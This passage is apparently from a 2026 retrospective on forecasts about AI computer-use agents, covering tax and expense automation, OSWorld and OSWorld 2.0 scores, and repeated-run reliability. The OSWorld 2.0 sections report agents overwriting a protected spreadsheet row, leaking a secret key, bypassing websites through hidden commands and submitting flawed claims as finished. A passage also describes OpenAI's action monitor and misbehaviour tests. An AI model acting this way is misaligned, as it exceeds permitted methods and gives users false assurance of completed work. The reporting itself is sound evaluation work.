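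Patel's paraphrase left out Douglas's condition and added chasing invoices and submitting the form, which nobody had mentioned in the exchange about taxes. Patel had some excuse for hearing a firm forecast, because later in the interview he described the researchers' view as one in which "computer use agents that are doing actual jobs" would exist within a year or two, and neither corrected him. But Douglas's forecast should not be marked wrong just because no agent can do everything on Patel's list.

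Patel said he would bet against the forecast, partly because an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done the job correctly, and processing images along the way takes extra computing power. He also said that the internet supplied enormous amounts of text for training language models but no comparable stock of recordings of people using computers. He conceded that models might already have learned a good deal from text about how software is laid out, or might write their own programs to practice on.

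Patel's remaining reason was that even simple-looking methods take a long time to get right. OpenAI's o1 learned to reason by practising on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. By Patel's count, OpenAI took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1 even though the idea sounds obvious. (It released a preview of o1 after eighteen months.) He expected computer use to be much harder.

Patel himself gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week, from tracking down receipts on different websites to sending the form to the IRS. He compared the computer-use agents of 2025 to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and noted that GPT-4 had followed four years later. Taken literally, the comparison gives a date of 2029. Patel thought the shortage of data would slow progress, but that more computing power and researchers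 might make up for it.

### Photoshop and flights

The Photoshop forecast was probably about right. Patel had asked only whether he could tell an AI to make the edits, and he didn't specify a success rate. OSWorld includes 26 tasks in GIMP, a free image editor with many of the same functions, and by June 2026 the best agents had scored above 80% on the test as a whole.

The total is only indirect evidence, though. An agent that scores 90% on 361 tasks fails about 36, which could include every GIMP task. An agent can also apply some effects with a few lines of code, without opening an editor, whereas Patel asked about telling an AI to "go on Photoshop" and Douglas's argument was about reading and operating a screen. A direct check would be to give an agent the same three edits in Photoshop, say twenty times, and count the failures.

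Flight booking is harder to score because the bar was higher. Patel assumed that an agent capable of the Photoshop task would have flights "totally solved", and Douglas agreed. One successful booking wouldn't show that, since a traveller would expect the agent to get the date, the passenger's name and the fare right nearly every time. OSWorld can't show it either. Its hotel task, for example, ends before payment.

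ChatGPT Work still asked users to confirm reservations in August 2026, three months after Douglas's date. Like Anthropic's advice about payments, this is only weak evidence of mistakes, but the customer still had to take part. An agent might also buy a ticket through an airline's API without using a web page. The traveller would still get the ticket, but the purchase would not be evidence for Douglas's claim that models were learning to use screens.

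The forecast was therefore reasonable as a claim that agents could book a flight. Whether flights were "totally solved" depends on how many flights agents booked and how many of those bookings went wrong, and neither product launches nor OSWorld scores provide those numbers.

### Receipts and expense reports

Douglas was most emphatic about expense reports, which he expected agents to handle reliably by the end of 2026. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, can do at least part of the job. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, it works in the folders and tools that the user chooses and "takes over your screen only when it has to". It usually doesn't need the screen for a folder of receipts, because it can read the files directly.

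Duke University's *What Claude Cowork Actually Does and What It Doesn't* (2026) describes a small trial from February. A member of the university gave Cowork a PDF receipt from a purchasing card and asked it to extract the details and produce a cover sheet for a report, which it did. Then the internet connection dropped for a couple of minutes and the program froze. Restarting the program and then the computer did not help.

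*The Last Human Hand*, a tax preparer's account of 15 April 2026, describes a larger job. The preparer gave Cowork 48 receipts, eight of which had to be split between two accounting categories. Cowork picked out those eight, did the arithmetic, and flagged a double payment the preparer had missed. The preparer still had to work out how the double payment had happened and how to correct the accounts.

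These trials are encouraging but very small, and they leave out entering the claim in an employer's own expense system, which is more likely to require using the screen. Douglas's forecast runs until 31 December. He was right about the easier half, since agents can already do the reading and sorting. Judging "reliably" requires knowing the error rate over hundreds of reports, which a company that sells expense software could measure much better than one user with a folder of receipts.

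### Tax returns in the 2026 filing season

Taxes have the best evidence of the four chores. Most Americans had to file their 2025 returns by 15 April 2026, a few weeks before the first of Douglas's dates. CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* cites an Adobe poll in which about 26% of people said they were using AI for their returns, up from 11% the year before.

Douglas was right that AI would not yet deserve a high degree of trust. The New York Times gave eight fictional tax situations to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to a reprint in The Star, *A word to the wise* (2026). The chatbots got the refund or the amount owed wrong by an average of more than $2,000. The most advanced models did better when the reporters sorted every piece of information by official form, but that sorting is much of the work of preparing a return. Woock, in *What AI Gets Right (and Very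 Wrong) About Taxes*, reports that three chatbots gave inconsistent answers when NerdWallet's researchers repeated a question. An executive at Intuit, which makes TurboTax, told Money (2026) that the company had tested the leading models and found them not yet reliable enough for tax preparation. Intuit's product competes with the chatbots, but its conclusion agrees with the newspaper's.

Douglas also seems to have been right that an agent would be able to click through tax software. The preparer in *The Last Human Hand* used a filing website and asked Cowork to complete a return that included individual stock sales and income from several states. Cowork, which had not run on the preparer's computer a few weeks earlier, filled in the forms and moved from page to page. The preparer watched and made every important decision, such as which box to tick for a stock sale, then reviewed every line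 and filed the return on time after a fifteen-hour working day. This is one enthusiast's account, but Douglas had predicted only that an agent would be able to do the task.

Perplexity, an AI search company, sold an agent designed to prepare tax returns. For *Can AI Do Your Taxes?*, PYMNTS staff uploaded a wage statement and answered questions about income and deductions. The agent completed a federal return in about 20 steps and calculated a tax balance $66 lower than a human preparer had. PYMNTS doesn't establish which figure was correct. The agent drafts returns but does not file them. Some early users complained that it missed state deductions or had to reload their documents partway through, and several went back to ordinary software.

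More systematic tests show how poorly the models did in April and how much they improved by autumn. For micro1's *Realm*, accountants and other tax professionals wrote complete cases with realistic wage and investment statements. The model had to decide which forms were necessary and fill in all of them. The best of three models, GPT-5.4, passed 28% of cases in at least one of three attempts. Even this may overstate how well it did, because no attempt by any model scored above 0.89, presumably out of 1, so a "pass" must have allowed some errors.

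*TaxCalcBench* (Bock and colleagues, 2025) set an easier task, in which the model receives all the facts about a taxpayer and only has to calculate the return. In mid-2025, the best models got fewer than a third of the 51 returns right. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) used returns from the same collection to test newer models on tax year 2025. GPT-6 got 38% entirely right unaided and 66% with web search. Claude Opus 5.5 got 64% with web search.

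The researchers then asked the models to write a tax program instead of filling in each return. They split the official forms into individual boxes, and a model wrote a short function for each box from the IRS instructions. They ran these functions on practice returns with known answers and had the model rewrite any function that gave a wrong value. They then tested the program on new returns. GPT-6's program got 95% of them right before any corrections and 100% afterwards. Other models did less well. Opus 5.5's program got 85% or 95% right, depending on how the researchers fed back its errors.

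The comparison is a little rough because the published percentages fit 50 returns for the direct method and 40 for the programs, although the paper describes a test set of 51. But this discrepancy can't explain the large gap between the methods, which suggests that calculation need not be an obstacle for an agent that can write and check code. However, the method involves no clicking, and somebody still has to supply the correct facts.

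Columbia DAPLab's *TaxLab* tests whether agents can get those facts. It gives them 55 invented cases for tax year 2025 but withholds some of the information. The agent has an empty workbook, IRS guidance and a simulated taxpayer who answers only the exact question asked. Claude Opus 5.5 got every checked field right in 64.0% of cases. Claude Fable 5.1 got the final result on Form 1040 right most often, in 81.8% of cases. The difference matters because a return with the correct refund can still contain a mistake that the IRS would care about.

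These results bear on Douglas's prediction that agents would learn to raise doubtful points with the user. An agent could hardly complete a case perfectly without asking for any missing facts that affected it, so the best agent presumably asked good questions in most cases. However, missing facts are easier to notice than doubtful points. A hotel bill that includes champagne has no missing figures, but the agent still has to realise that it should ask whether the champagne was for a client.

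These scores don't show how agents compare with ordinary taxpayers, because the tests grade them against answers that accountants wrote or approved. Douglas had a point when he asked how many returns Patel would get wrong, since an agent that gets 64% of difficult returns perfectly right may do better than many people who file their own. But Patel used "reliably" to mean that someone could hand over the job without checking it, and the agent would be a bad choice for that.

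### Whether someone cared

The best-documented efforts to automate tax preparation in 2026 came from outside the big labs. *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* (Gaetano, 2026) reported in June on a specialist agent that its maker said could handle nearly every part of preparing a Form 1040. The guarantee shows that the company will stand behind the agent, but it doesn't establish the agent's error rate. In October, the makers of CCH Axcess, software for accounting firms, added an agent that prepares returns. *CCH Axcess Adds Agentic AI for Tax Preparation* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes the agent's output as a starting point for a professional's review.

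Intuit connected TurboTax to Claude and ChatGPT. Two months after its executive's warning about AI, Intuit (2026) told customers that they could trust AI with their taxes if it had the right backing, and offered them "expert-backed AI". Intuit's *How do I access TurboTax tools in Claude?* lists tools including a refund estimate, a comparison of filing options and a search for a human tax expert. Claude calls these tools directly instead of operating TurboTax on the screen. They are useful, but they do far less than an agent that goes through a user's inbox and completes the whole return.

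Douglas's year-end forecast for taxes is ill-posed because it depends on a lab caring enough about the task. If agents fail, he can say that no lab did, and outsiders can't easily find out how much a lab has trained its models on the tax code. His estimate of one person-month looks too optimistic, since companies that specialise in taxes have spent longer and still recommend review. Patel's firmer version, which runs until 31 December 2026, is almost certainly too early. The best agents make at least one mistake in about a third of TaxLab's cases, even though those cases don't require them to search anybody's email or write to a supplier.

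### How Patel's reasons held up

Patel's worry about feedback was partly right, but Han and colleagues' method shows how to get around the problem for calculations. A whole tax return is a long task with one result at the end, but a program can check each of the form's hundreds of boxes separately. TaxLab's 3,142 tax rules can generate the right answer for any case they cover, so a lab could use a similar set to train a model. This supports Douglas's view that progress depends on turning a task into a feedback loop.

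But "slightly harder" understated the difficulty of a job like Patel's. No script can decide whether a particular dinner was a business expense without knowing who was there, and a supplier may take a week to answer an email. OSWorld's tasks are too short for its high scores to refute this objection. OSWorld 2.0 tests it better because its tasks are much longer.

micro1's results also show accuracy falling over the course of a tax return. Models passed about 50% of the checks on figures copied from a document, 40% on intermediate calculations and 23% on final amounts. micro1 attributes the decline to errors that build up from step to step. Multiplying the chance of success at each step would predict far fewer correct final amounts, so some returns must be much easier for the models than others.

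Data was scarce, but the labs got around much of the shortage by paying for the practice environments that Patel later discussed with Amodei. The best OSWorld score doubled between July 2025 and August 2026, much faster than one would expect if missing data had been a serious barrier to short tasks.

Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, saw the same spending as support for a broader doubt. He accepted that it made sense to teach a model common tools such as browsers once and for all, but argued that most jobs also depend on skills particular to one company. He described a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. Patel replied that nobody will build a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its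 next small task. Douglas had conceded much of this when he made his forecast about taxes depend on whether someone cared. The two men disagreed mainly about how much ordinary work models would have to be taught separately, and less about what models could learn.

Patel's expectation that methods would mature slowly has fared worst. Fourteen months after his essay, agents were scoring well above the students on short tasks. Opinions of coding agents changed even faster. Karpathy called agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*. Douglas's claim that computer use would follow coding after some delay looks good by comparison, at least for tasks a program can check.

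Patel's date of 2028 for small-business taxes is still open. He expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027 from agents that could not yet handle a week-long project, and Cowork's navigation of a tax website under constant supervision fits that description well. His general outlook has changed more. In June 2025, he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any office role. In November 2026, he said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that he expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 2030. Such a system could presumably do a podcast company's taxes, so his new forecast implies that AI will be able to do them by 2030, at most two years after his original date.

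## Passing the human baseline and meeting a harder test, 2026

Douglas had expected computer use to catch up once the labs focused on it, and on short tasks it largely did. The best official score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 72.6% in December 2025 to 90.2% in July 2026, and companies began selling agents that work on the customer's own computer. In June, however, OSWorld's makers released a test with much longer tasks, and the best agent fully completed only about one in five of them.

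### Scores on OSWorld-Verified

Some of the 2026 scores are official, and the companies that make the models reported the others. According to Xie and colleagues' OSWorld website, a score is official if OSWorld's team ran the agent's code itself or accepted records of the runs from an institution it trusts. The official results below come from Yutori's copy of the leaderboard. The companies' own results come from Steel.dev, a site that tracks AI test scores, and from a comparison by R&D World (2026).

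| Date in 2026 | System | Kind | Score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Single model | 72.7% | Anthropic |
| 25 February | HIPPO Agent, using Claude Opus 4.5 | Scaffold | 74.5% | Official board |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 | Single model | 75.0% | OpenAI |
| 17 April | OpenAPA, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scaffold | 78.3% | Official board |
| 20 April | Holo3 | Single model, specialised | 80.4% | Official board |
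| 21 May | Pointer Agent, using Claude Opus 4.7 | Scaffold | 83.6% | Official board |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Single model | 83.4% | Anthropic |
| By June | GPT-5.5 | Single model | 78.7% | OpenAI |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | Single model | 85.0% | Anthropic |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Single model | 80.7% | Official board |
| 25 July | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Scaffold | 90.2% | Official board |
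| 1 August | Claude Fable 5 | Single model | 86.0% | Official board |
| 3 August | Qwen3.8-Max | Single model | 86.1% | Alibaba |
| 22 September | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Single model | 82.0% | Xiaomi |

The official result for Fable 5 is within a point of Anthropic's own, which is some reason to trust the companies' figures. Fable 5 had no special tool for running code in the official test, so it had to work through the screen, although agents can always open a terminal there and type commands.

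A model's score also depends on the software that connects it to the computer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.5% when Anthropic launched it in February and 72.1% on the official board in March. Anthropic then fixed the model's zoom tool and changed the limit on how much it could write per turn. With these changes, Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5%. The gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5 is 12.5 points by launch scores, but only 6.5 points when Anthropic tests both the same way. The table therefore makes the models themselves look as if they improved faster than they did, though customers benefit from better software too.

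The 90.2% comes from one run of a scaffold that could also run code. Scores may not go much higher, because Epoch AI found serious errors in about a tenth of the tasks. The labs have also begun to switch to other benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a model released in early September, compares the model with its rivals on the newer OSWorld 2.0 instead. The latest entries in Steel.dev's October list are from Xiaomi, dated 22 September.

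### When agents passed the students

On 23 October 2025, a start-up named The AGI Company reported a score of 76.3% for its OSAgent, the earliest claim to have beaten the students' 72.4%. The official leaderboard doesn't list that result, and the company had trained OSAgent on OSWorld's virtual machines, whereas the students had never seen the programs. If the score is sound, agents reached the students' level within the year Amodei had allowed but were still short of his 80%.

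In December 2025, the combined system scored 72.6%, the first official score above the students', but its lead was less than one task out of 361. Claude Opus 4.6, working alone, beat the students by about one task in February 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% in March, nine or ten tasks ahead of the students, so March 2026 is the best date for a clear pass by a general-purpose model working alone. Even this comparison is slightly inexact, because the students took the test before it was repaired.

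Holo3, a small model H Company trained specifically to operate computers, was the first on the official board to reach 80%. Its score of 80.4% is the average of two runs and, judging by their spread, one fell below 80%. Claude Opus 4.8 appears to have been the first general-purpose model to pass 80% on its own, at the end of May.

If Holo3 counts, a model therefore reached Amodei's lower figure of 80% about five months after his date. If *AI 2027*'s deadline for 80% was the end of April, Holo3 met it ten days early and Opus 4.8 missed it by a month. Opus 4.8 is the fairer comparison because the scenario described a leading company's general-purpose model, but a one-month miss is small for a forecast made a year ahead.

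### Agents on customers' own computers

Unlike Operator, the best-known products of 2026 could reach the user's own files and programs. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper introducing their harder test, XLANG Lab and its collaborators name three: Anthropic's Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source agent OpenClaw. All three can browse the web, manage files, write and run code, and operate desktop programs.

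Access was also wider than at Operator's launch. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to all paying ChatGPT subscribers, from Plus upwards, and to developers. Large organisations had no access until an administrator turned it on. OpenAI advertised the model for filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising calendars. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* suggested that businesses might no longer need a special connection to each program they wanted to automate.

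The main limits concerned what Astra could do unsupervised. It is supposed to make sensible assumptions when routine details are missing, but wait for the user before a consequential decision. Separate software monitors its reasoning and actions and can pause a task until the user has reviewed it. In the API, the task stops instead. OpenAI warned that these checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

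OpenAI's test results justified the checks. The company gave several models computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, produced bad outcomes in 22.0% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 9.5% and Astra in 2.4%. An automatic reviewer cut Sol's rate to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%. OpenAI designed the test itself, and ordinary work should go wrong less often than these tasks. But an office that ran hundreds of tasks a day would still notice a failure rate far below 1.8% if the failures included deleted files.

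There is less evidence from outside the big labs. Browser Use, which makes open-source software for web agents, tested Fable 5 on 100 tasks on live websites, such as searching, filling in forms and downloading files. According to Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, the model completed 80%, 12 points more than GPT-5.5. The test cost $580.87, or nearly $6 a task, which the company called exorbitant. Like the small trials of Claude Cowork, this result suggests that the agent can do a great deal but still needs checking.

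### A test that takes a person an hour and a half

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 because it thought high scores on the original test overstated progress. The new test has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes on the original. The new median is approximate because the two people who timed each task gave broad ranges, such as two to five hours. About 70% of the tasks take more than an hour.

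The agent works on a desktop with ordinary programs and 31 websites that XLANG Lab built for the test, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. Unlike the live websites in the original test, these stay the same from run to run. The testers can also send the agent new messages while it works. Some tasks' instructions leave out something important, and the agent can ask a simulated user, which is a language model given only certain facts.

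Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, most of which examine the final state of the files and websites. The partial score is the share of the available credit that the agent earns, while full completion requires passing every checkpoint. An agent that fills in 26 fields correctly and one incorrectly can therefore have a very high partial score without completing the task. Language models judge a few things that a script can't, such as whether an email suits the occasion, and these account for 11.5% of the total credit.

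The agents could take up to 500 steps per task. These were the main results in June:

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $7 |

Opus 4.8 had just scored more than 83% on OSWorld-Verified. On the new test it earned over half the credit but finished only about 22 of the 108 tasks. Dividing its cost by its completion rate gives about $350 per finished task. A person paid $60 an hour would do the median task for $96.

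### An expense claim in 493 steps

One of the tasks is an expense report, the chore Douglas was most confident agents would do reliably by the end of 2026. The user has attended a conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants to be reimbursed for registration, flights and lodging. The employer's reimbursement policy is open on the screen. The agent has to find the receipts in the user's inbox and the charges in a bank account, then file the claim on an awkward expenses website.

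In the run that XLANG Lab describes, the agent first read the policy, which gives a different account code for each type of expense. It then went through the inbox. An Airbnb receipt for four nights listed $1,846.00 for the room, a $260.61 service fee and $247.38 in tax, and the agent had to pick out the total of $2,353.99. The form required an employee number and a cost centre. The user hadn't supplied either, but the agent found both in an old claim that the user had told it to consult.

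About halfway through, the agent compared the receipts with the bank charges. It then wrote a short program to assemble three evidence documents, filled in five expense lines, attached the documents, chose an approver and submitted the claim.

The agent earned 76% of the credit. It entered the wrong location for some of the daily allowances and left some images out of the attachments, so OSWorld 2.0 counts the task as incomplete. An accounts department might send the claim back, and the traveller could perhaps fix it in ten minutes, having still saved most of an afternoon. But the agent submitted the claim as if it were finished, so the traveller would first have to find out that something was wrong.

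### Where the agents went wrong

The agents could mostly click, type and write code well enough. XLANG Lab found that losing track of the task was a more common cause of failure. Agents forgot a file format the user had specified, missed a message that arrived while they were working, or guessed when they should have asked.

In a purchase-order task, a manager changes the rules in the team chat while the agent works. One message grants an exception for a camera, and a later one raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that read the chat only at the start would fill in the form using the old rules. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a row it was supposed to protect. Opus 4.7 preserved the spreadsheet but missed one late approval.

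Agents also rarely went back over their work. Even the models that did this most often spent under 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes. This is a serious weakness in long tasks, where an early error can spoil hours of later work.

Some failures came from the way agents see the screen. In one task, a hotel-booking site shows an advertisement that drifts around the page. A person would close it easily, but the agent has to find the close button in a screenshot, and the button has moved by the time it clicks. In another task, the agent had to build a metal bracket in a design program from an engineering drawing. The result looked plausible but had the wrong dimensions, and it earned 35% of the credit.

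Longer tasks were harder, but length doesn't explain all the failures. GPT-5.5 completed only six of the 25 tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. None of the four models in this comparison completed any of the 17 longest tasks. They may still have had some chance of success, since an agent with a one-in-twenty chance at each of those tasks would complete none of them 42% of the time.

Full marks did not always mean good work either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a perfect main score on a programming project but published a secret key along with the code. GPT-5.5 got past the drifting advertisement by reading the website's code and calling hidden commands, which brought up the right hotel room without using the booking page properly. An employer would object to that kind of workaround in a payroll system, even if a hotel customer might not mind it. Across 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, agents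 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks.

### Scores since June

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 rose quickly. XLANG Lab noted that OpenAI and Meta were already using the test to evaluate new models. Yutori last checked the official board in September for its *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), and the board had not changed since 25 June. The later figures therefore come from companies and from two of the test's co-authors, Snorkel AI and Simular. The table draws on Steel.dev's list from late November and Snorkel AI's own leaderboard, *Computer Use*.

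| System | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI, on its own leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, in Steel.dev's list |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| Simular Sai (scaffold) | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, on the tasks that work offline |
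| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 69.2% | Google, on the tasks that work offline, best of three runs |

The two results for Opus 5 differ by 13 points even though Snorkel AI ran both at maximum effort. This may be because XLANG Lab changed some tasks and their grading in August. Scaffolds also complicate the results. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes one in which the same language model does the tasks, plays the user and grades the parts that need judgement. The model may grade its own work leniently, although scripts award most of the credit.

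These problems make the ranking unreliable, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. The best agents now complete roughly 30% to 45% of tasks, up from about 20% in June. They are also cheaper and faster. Simular reported a cost of $15.70 per task, or about $56 per finished task, a sixth of Opus 4.8's cost in June. OpenAI estimated that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, less than half the median time for a skilled person. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, is not on Steel.dev's list.

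Astra's score of 72.6% is partial credit on long tasks, while the students' 72.4% is the share of short tasks they completed. TechRadar reported that Astra "scored 72.6%", which readers could mistake for matching the students. OpenAI's results table labels the score correctly but gives no rate of full completion. Other systems with partial scores between 67% and 73% fully completed 28% to 39% of the tasks, so Astra probably completed about a third.

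Epoch AI charts full completion, while Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score because it separates them better. Partial score is sensible for comparing models, but full completion is more useful for someone deciding whether to hand over a job, since a half-finished visa application is of little use.

### Moved goalposts or a better measure?

A forecaster who expected agents to match people on OSWorld could fairly complain that the standard has changed. Xie and colleagues set the human baseline in 2024, agents beat it, and within months the same laboratory had a new test on which agents do badly. The new test includes building a metal bracket from a drawing, which nobody promised in 2023 when predicting that an AI would book flights.

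The new test is also strict. A careful person who gets each checkpoint right 98% of the time would get all 27 right in only 58% of tasks, if the errors were independent. XLANG Lab had two people complete each task to check that it was possible, but its main results include no human success rate like the students' 72.4%. The 20.6% therefore can't be read as 20.6% of human ability.

XLANG Lab also looked for situations that older tests had neglected and that might expose agents' weaknesses, so the tasks are not a random sample of office work. A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of them, often after learning the software from online tutorials. The annotators drew on real documents and discussions, but people who do these jobs every day might have chosen duller and easier tasks. The grading has faults too. In one visa application, Opus 4.7 detected that the applicant's bank certificate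 was $6,000 short, requested a new one and submitted the form, but lost credit because of a problem in the grading script.

OSWorld 2.0 is arguably a correction, because it comes closer to testing what people had promised. Weil spoke of sending ChatGPT off to do a bunch of work, and Altman of agents joining the workforce. A two-minute task with the right file already open is a poor test of either. It is too short to show whether an agent will remember a rule it read an hour earlier. One model scored 83% on the short test but finished 21% of the long one, so the short test evidently left out a large part of the job.

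Other researchers had reached a similar conclusion about short tests. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists two more sets of long professional tasks, Agents' Last Exam and WeaveBench, which mix screen work with code and typed commands. Researchers normally replace a test once the best systems score close to the maximum, and the earlier result still counts.

Which view is right depends on the prediction. Forecasts of an OSWorld score should be judged by OSWorld, not by a harder test released later. By that measure, agents reached human level on short computer tasks in early 2026. OSWorld 2.0 is much better evidence for judging predictions about handing over real work, and by November the best agents still left more than half of its tasks unfinished. The complaint about severity is reasonable, but people would also have to fail a very large share of the tasks for the agents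 to match them. XLANG Lab could settle the matter by giving the 108 tasks to experienced office workers and grading their work with the same scripts.

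## Whether agents that succeed once succeed every time

Most OSWorld scores are based on one attempt at each task, or the average of a few. Rabbit, Amodei and Douglas all spoke of reliability, which is a stricter standard. The most direct evidence of reliability comes from giving an agent the same task repeatedly, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did in April 2026.

### Repeated runs on OSWorld

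The researchers ran six models three times on each of 361 OSWorld tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Kimi 2.5 were strong models at the time. The other three were smaller open models, which the researchers could control more closely.

| Model | Average success rate | Solved in all three runs | Solved in some runs | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 14–27% | 12–25% |
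| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 18–37% | 18–36% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 23–45% | 19–42% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% | 22.2% | 16–32% | 46–62% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% | 15.2% | 15–30% | 55–70% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 15–30% | 57–72% |

The last two columns are ranges because the two published figures don't determine them exactly. For example, Claude succeeded in about 760 of its 1,083 runs. It solved about 221 of the 361 tasks all three times, for a pass^3 (the chance that all three attempts succeed) of 61.2%. Those tasks account for 663 of the successes, which leaves 97 spread over the other 140 tasks. If each of the 97 fell on a different task, Claude solved 97 tasks once and never solved 43. If they came in pairs, with one left over, it solved 49 tasks some of the time and never solved 91.

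The researchers also report a longer series, in which GPT-5 attempted each task ten times. It solved about 36% of tasks every time, roughly 42% only some of the time, and the other 22% never. The 36% is more encouraging than it may look, because GPT-5 evidently had a large set of tasks it could do dependably. If every attempt at every task had the same 58% chance of success, it would have solved fewer than one task in a hundred all ten times.

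### Randomness and ambiguous instructions

Language models choose their words partly at random. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested whether removing this randomness would make agents consistent, using the three small models. They made each model always choose its most likely next word and prevented other requests running on the same hardware from affecting the calculation.

OpenCUA's pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% and UI-TARS's from 15.2% to 20.5%, but Qwen's fell from 22.2% to 16.6%. The gap between the average success rate and pass^3, a rough measure of inconsistency, shrank by about a fifth for OpenCUA and a sixth for UI-TARS but grew for Qwen. Much of the inconsistency must therefore come from something other than the agent's own randomness. If a page loads a second later, the agent gets a different screenshot and may act differently even if it has none. Making the models follow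 the same written plan in every run didn't consistently help either.

Small changes to the desktop can also affect whether an agent succeeds every time. The researchers changed the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, time zone and dock position, none of which affects how to do the tasks. When two of Claude's three runs used altered desktops, the share of tasks it solved in all three fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell by about four points, which could be chance, and Kimi's hardly changed.

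Ambiguous instructions had a larger effect on GPT-5 and Claude. One task asks the agent to "make Times New Roman the default font", which could apply to the open document or to every future one. Another asks for a "note" on a slide, which could be a comment or a speaker's note. An agent that interprets the same request differently in two runs will pass one and fail the other without making a technical mistake.

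To measure this, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions to state what the grading script checks. They also kept the original instructions and let the agent retry a failed task up to five times, either telling it only that it had failed or having a simulated user tell it what was wrong.

| Share of tasks solved in all three runs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | Kimi 2.5 |
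|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 61.2% | 45.4% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 67.3% | 57.6% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only of the failure | 66.8% | 55.7% | 49.6% |
| Retries, told what was wrong | 70.6% | 63.2% | 63.4% |

Clearer instructions removed about 22% of GPT-5's shortfall from a perfect score, 16% of Claude's and 4% of Kimi's. Comparing these percentages with the results for randomness can't show how much each cause contributes, because the two experiments used different models and the causes overlap.

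The effect of ambiguity is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because some of the clearer instructions also made the task easier. One task was to add the researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet, and the new wording included the address of his Google Scholar page, which the agent previously had to find. Other rewrites worked around faults in the test. In one task, the user wants five addresses in Shenzhen, but the faulty script accepts exactly three, so the rewritten request asks for three. In another, the user wants to stop the screen dimming when inactive. Claude changed the setting for dimming, but the script checks a different setting. The researchers count this as ambiguity, though Claude's first attempt was arguably what the user had asked for. Agents are therefore somewhat more dependable on these tasks than their raw scores indicate.

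With retries, the share of tasks Kimi solved every time rose from about a third to nearly two-thirds, which shows how much a knowledgeable supervisor can help. But the simulated user could see the grading results, and an employer would have to check the work to give such exact feedback. It would be better for the agent to ask which default font the user means before changing anything.

Agents may also choose a different method each time. Starting from the rewritten instructions, the researchers compared each model's successful and failed runs and gave it a plan based on what had worked. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell and then nearly recovered. The researchers suspect Claude didn't improve because it often works through code, whose effects don't appear in the screenshots they used to write the plans.

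### Whether reliability keeps up with capability

In the OSWorld results, an agent that succeeded once would usually succeed again, but not every time, and the more capable models were more dependable. Dividing pass^3 by the average success rate gives the chance that, if one run succeeds, the other two do as well. That chance is 87% for Claude, 79% for GPT-5, 70% for Kimi, and between 55% and 67% for the small models.

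Newer models have much higher scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on the official OSWorld-Verified leaderboard in August. If it repeated its successes as often as Sonnet 4.6 did, it would solve about 75% of the tasks in three out of three attempts.

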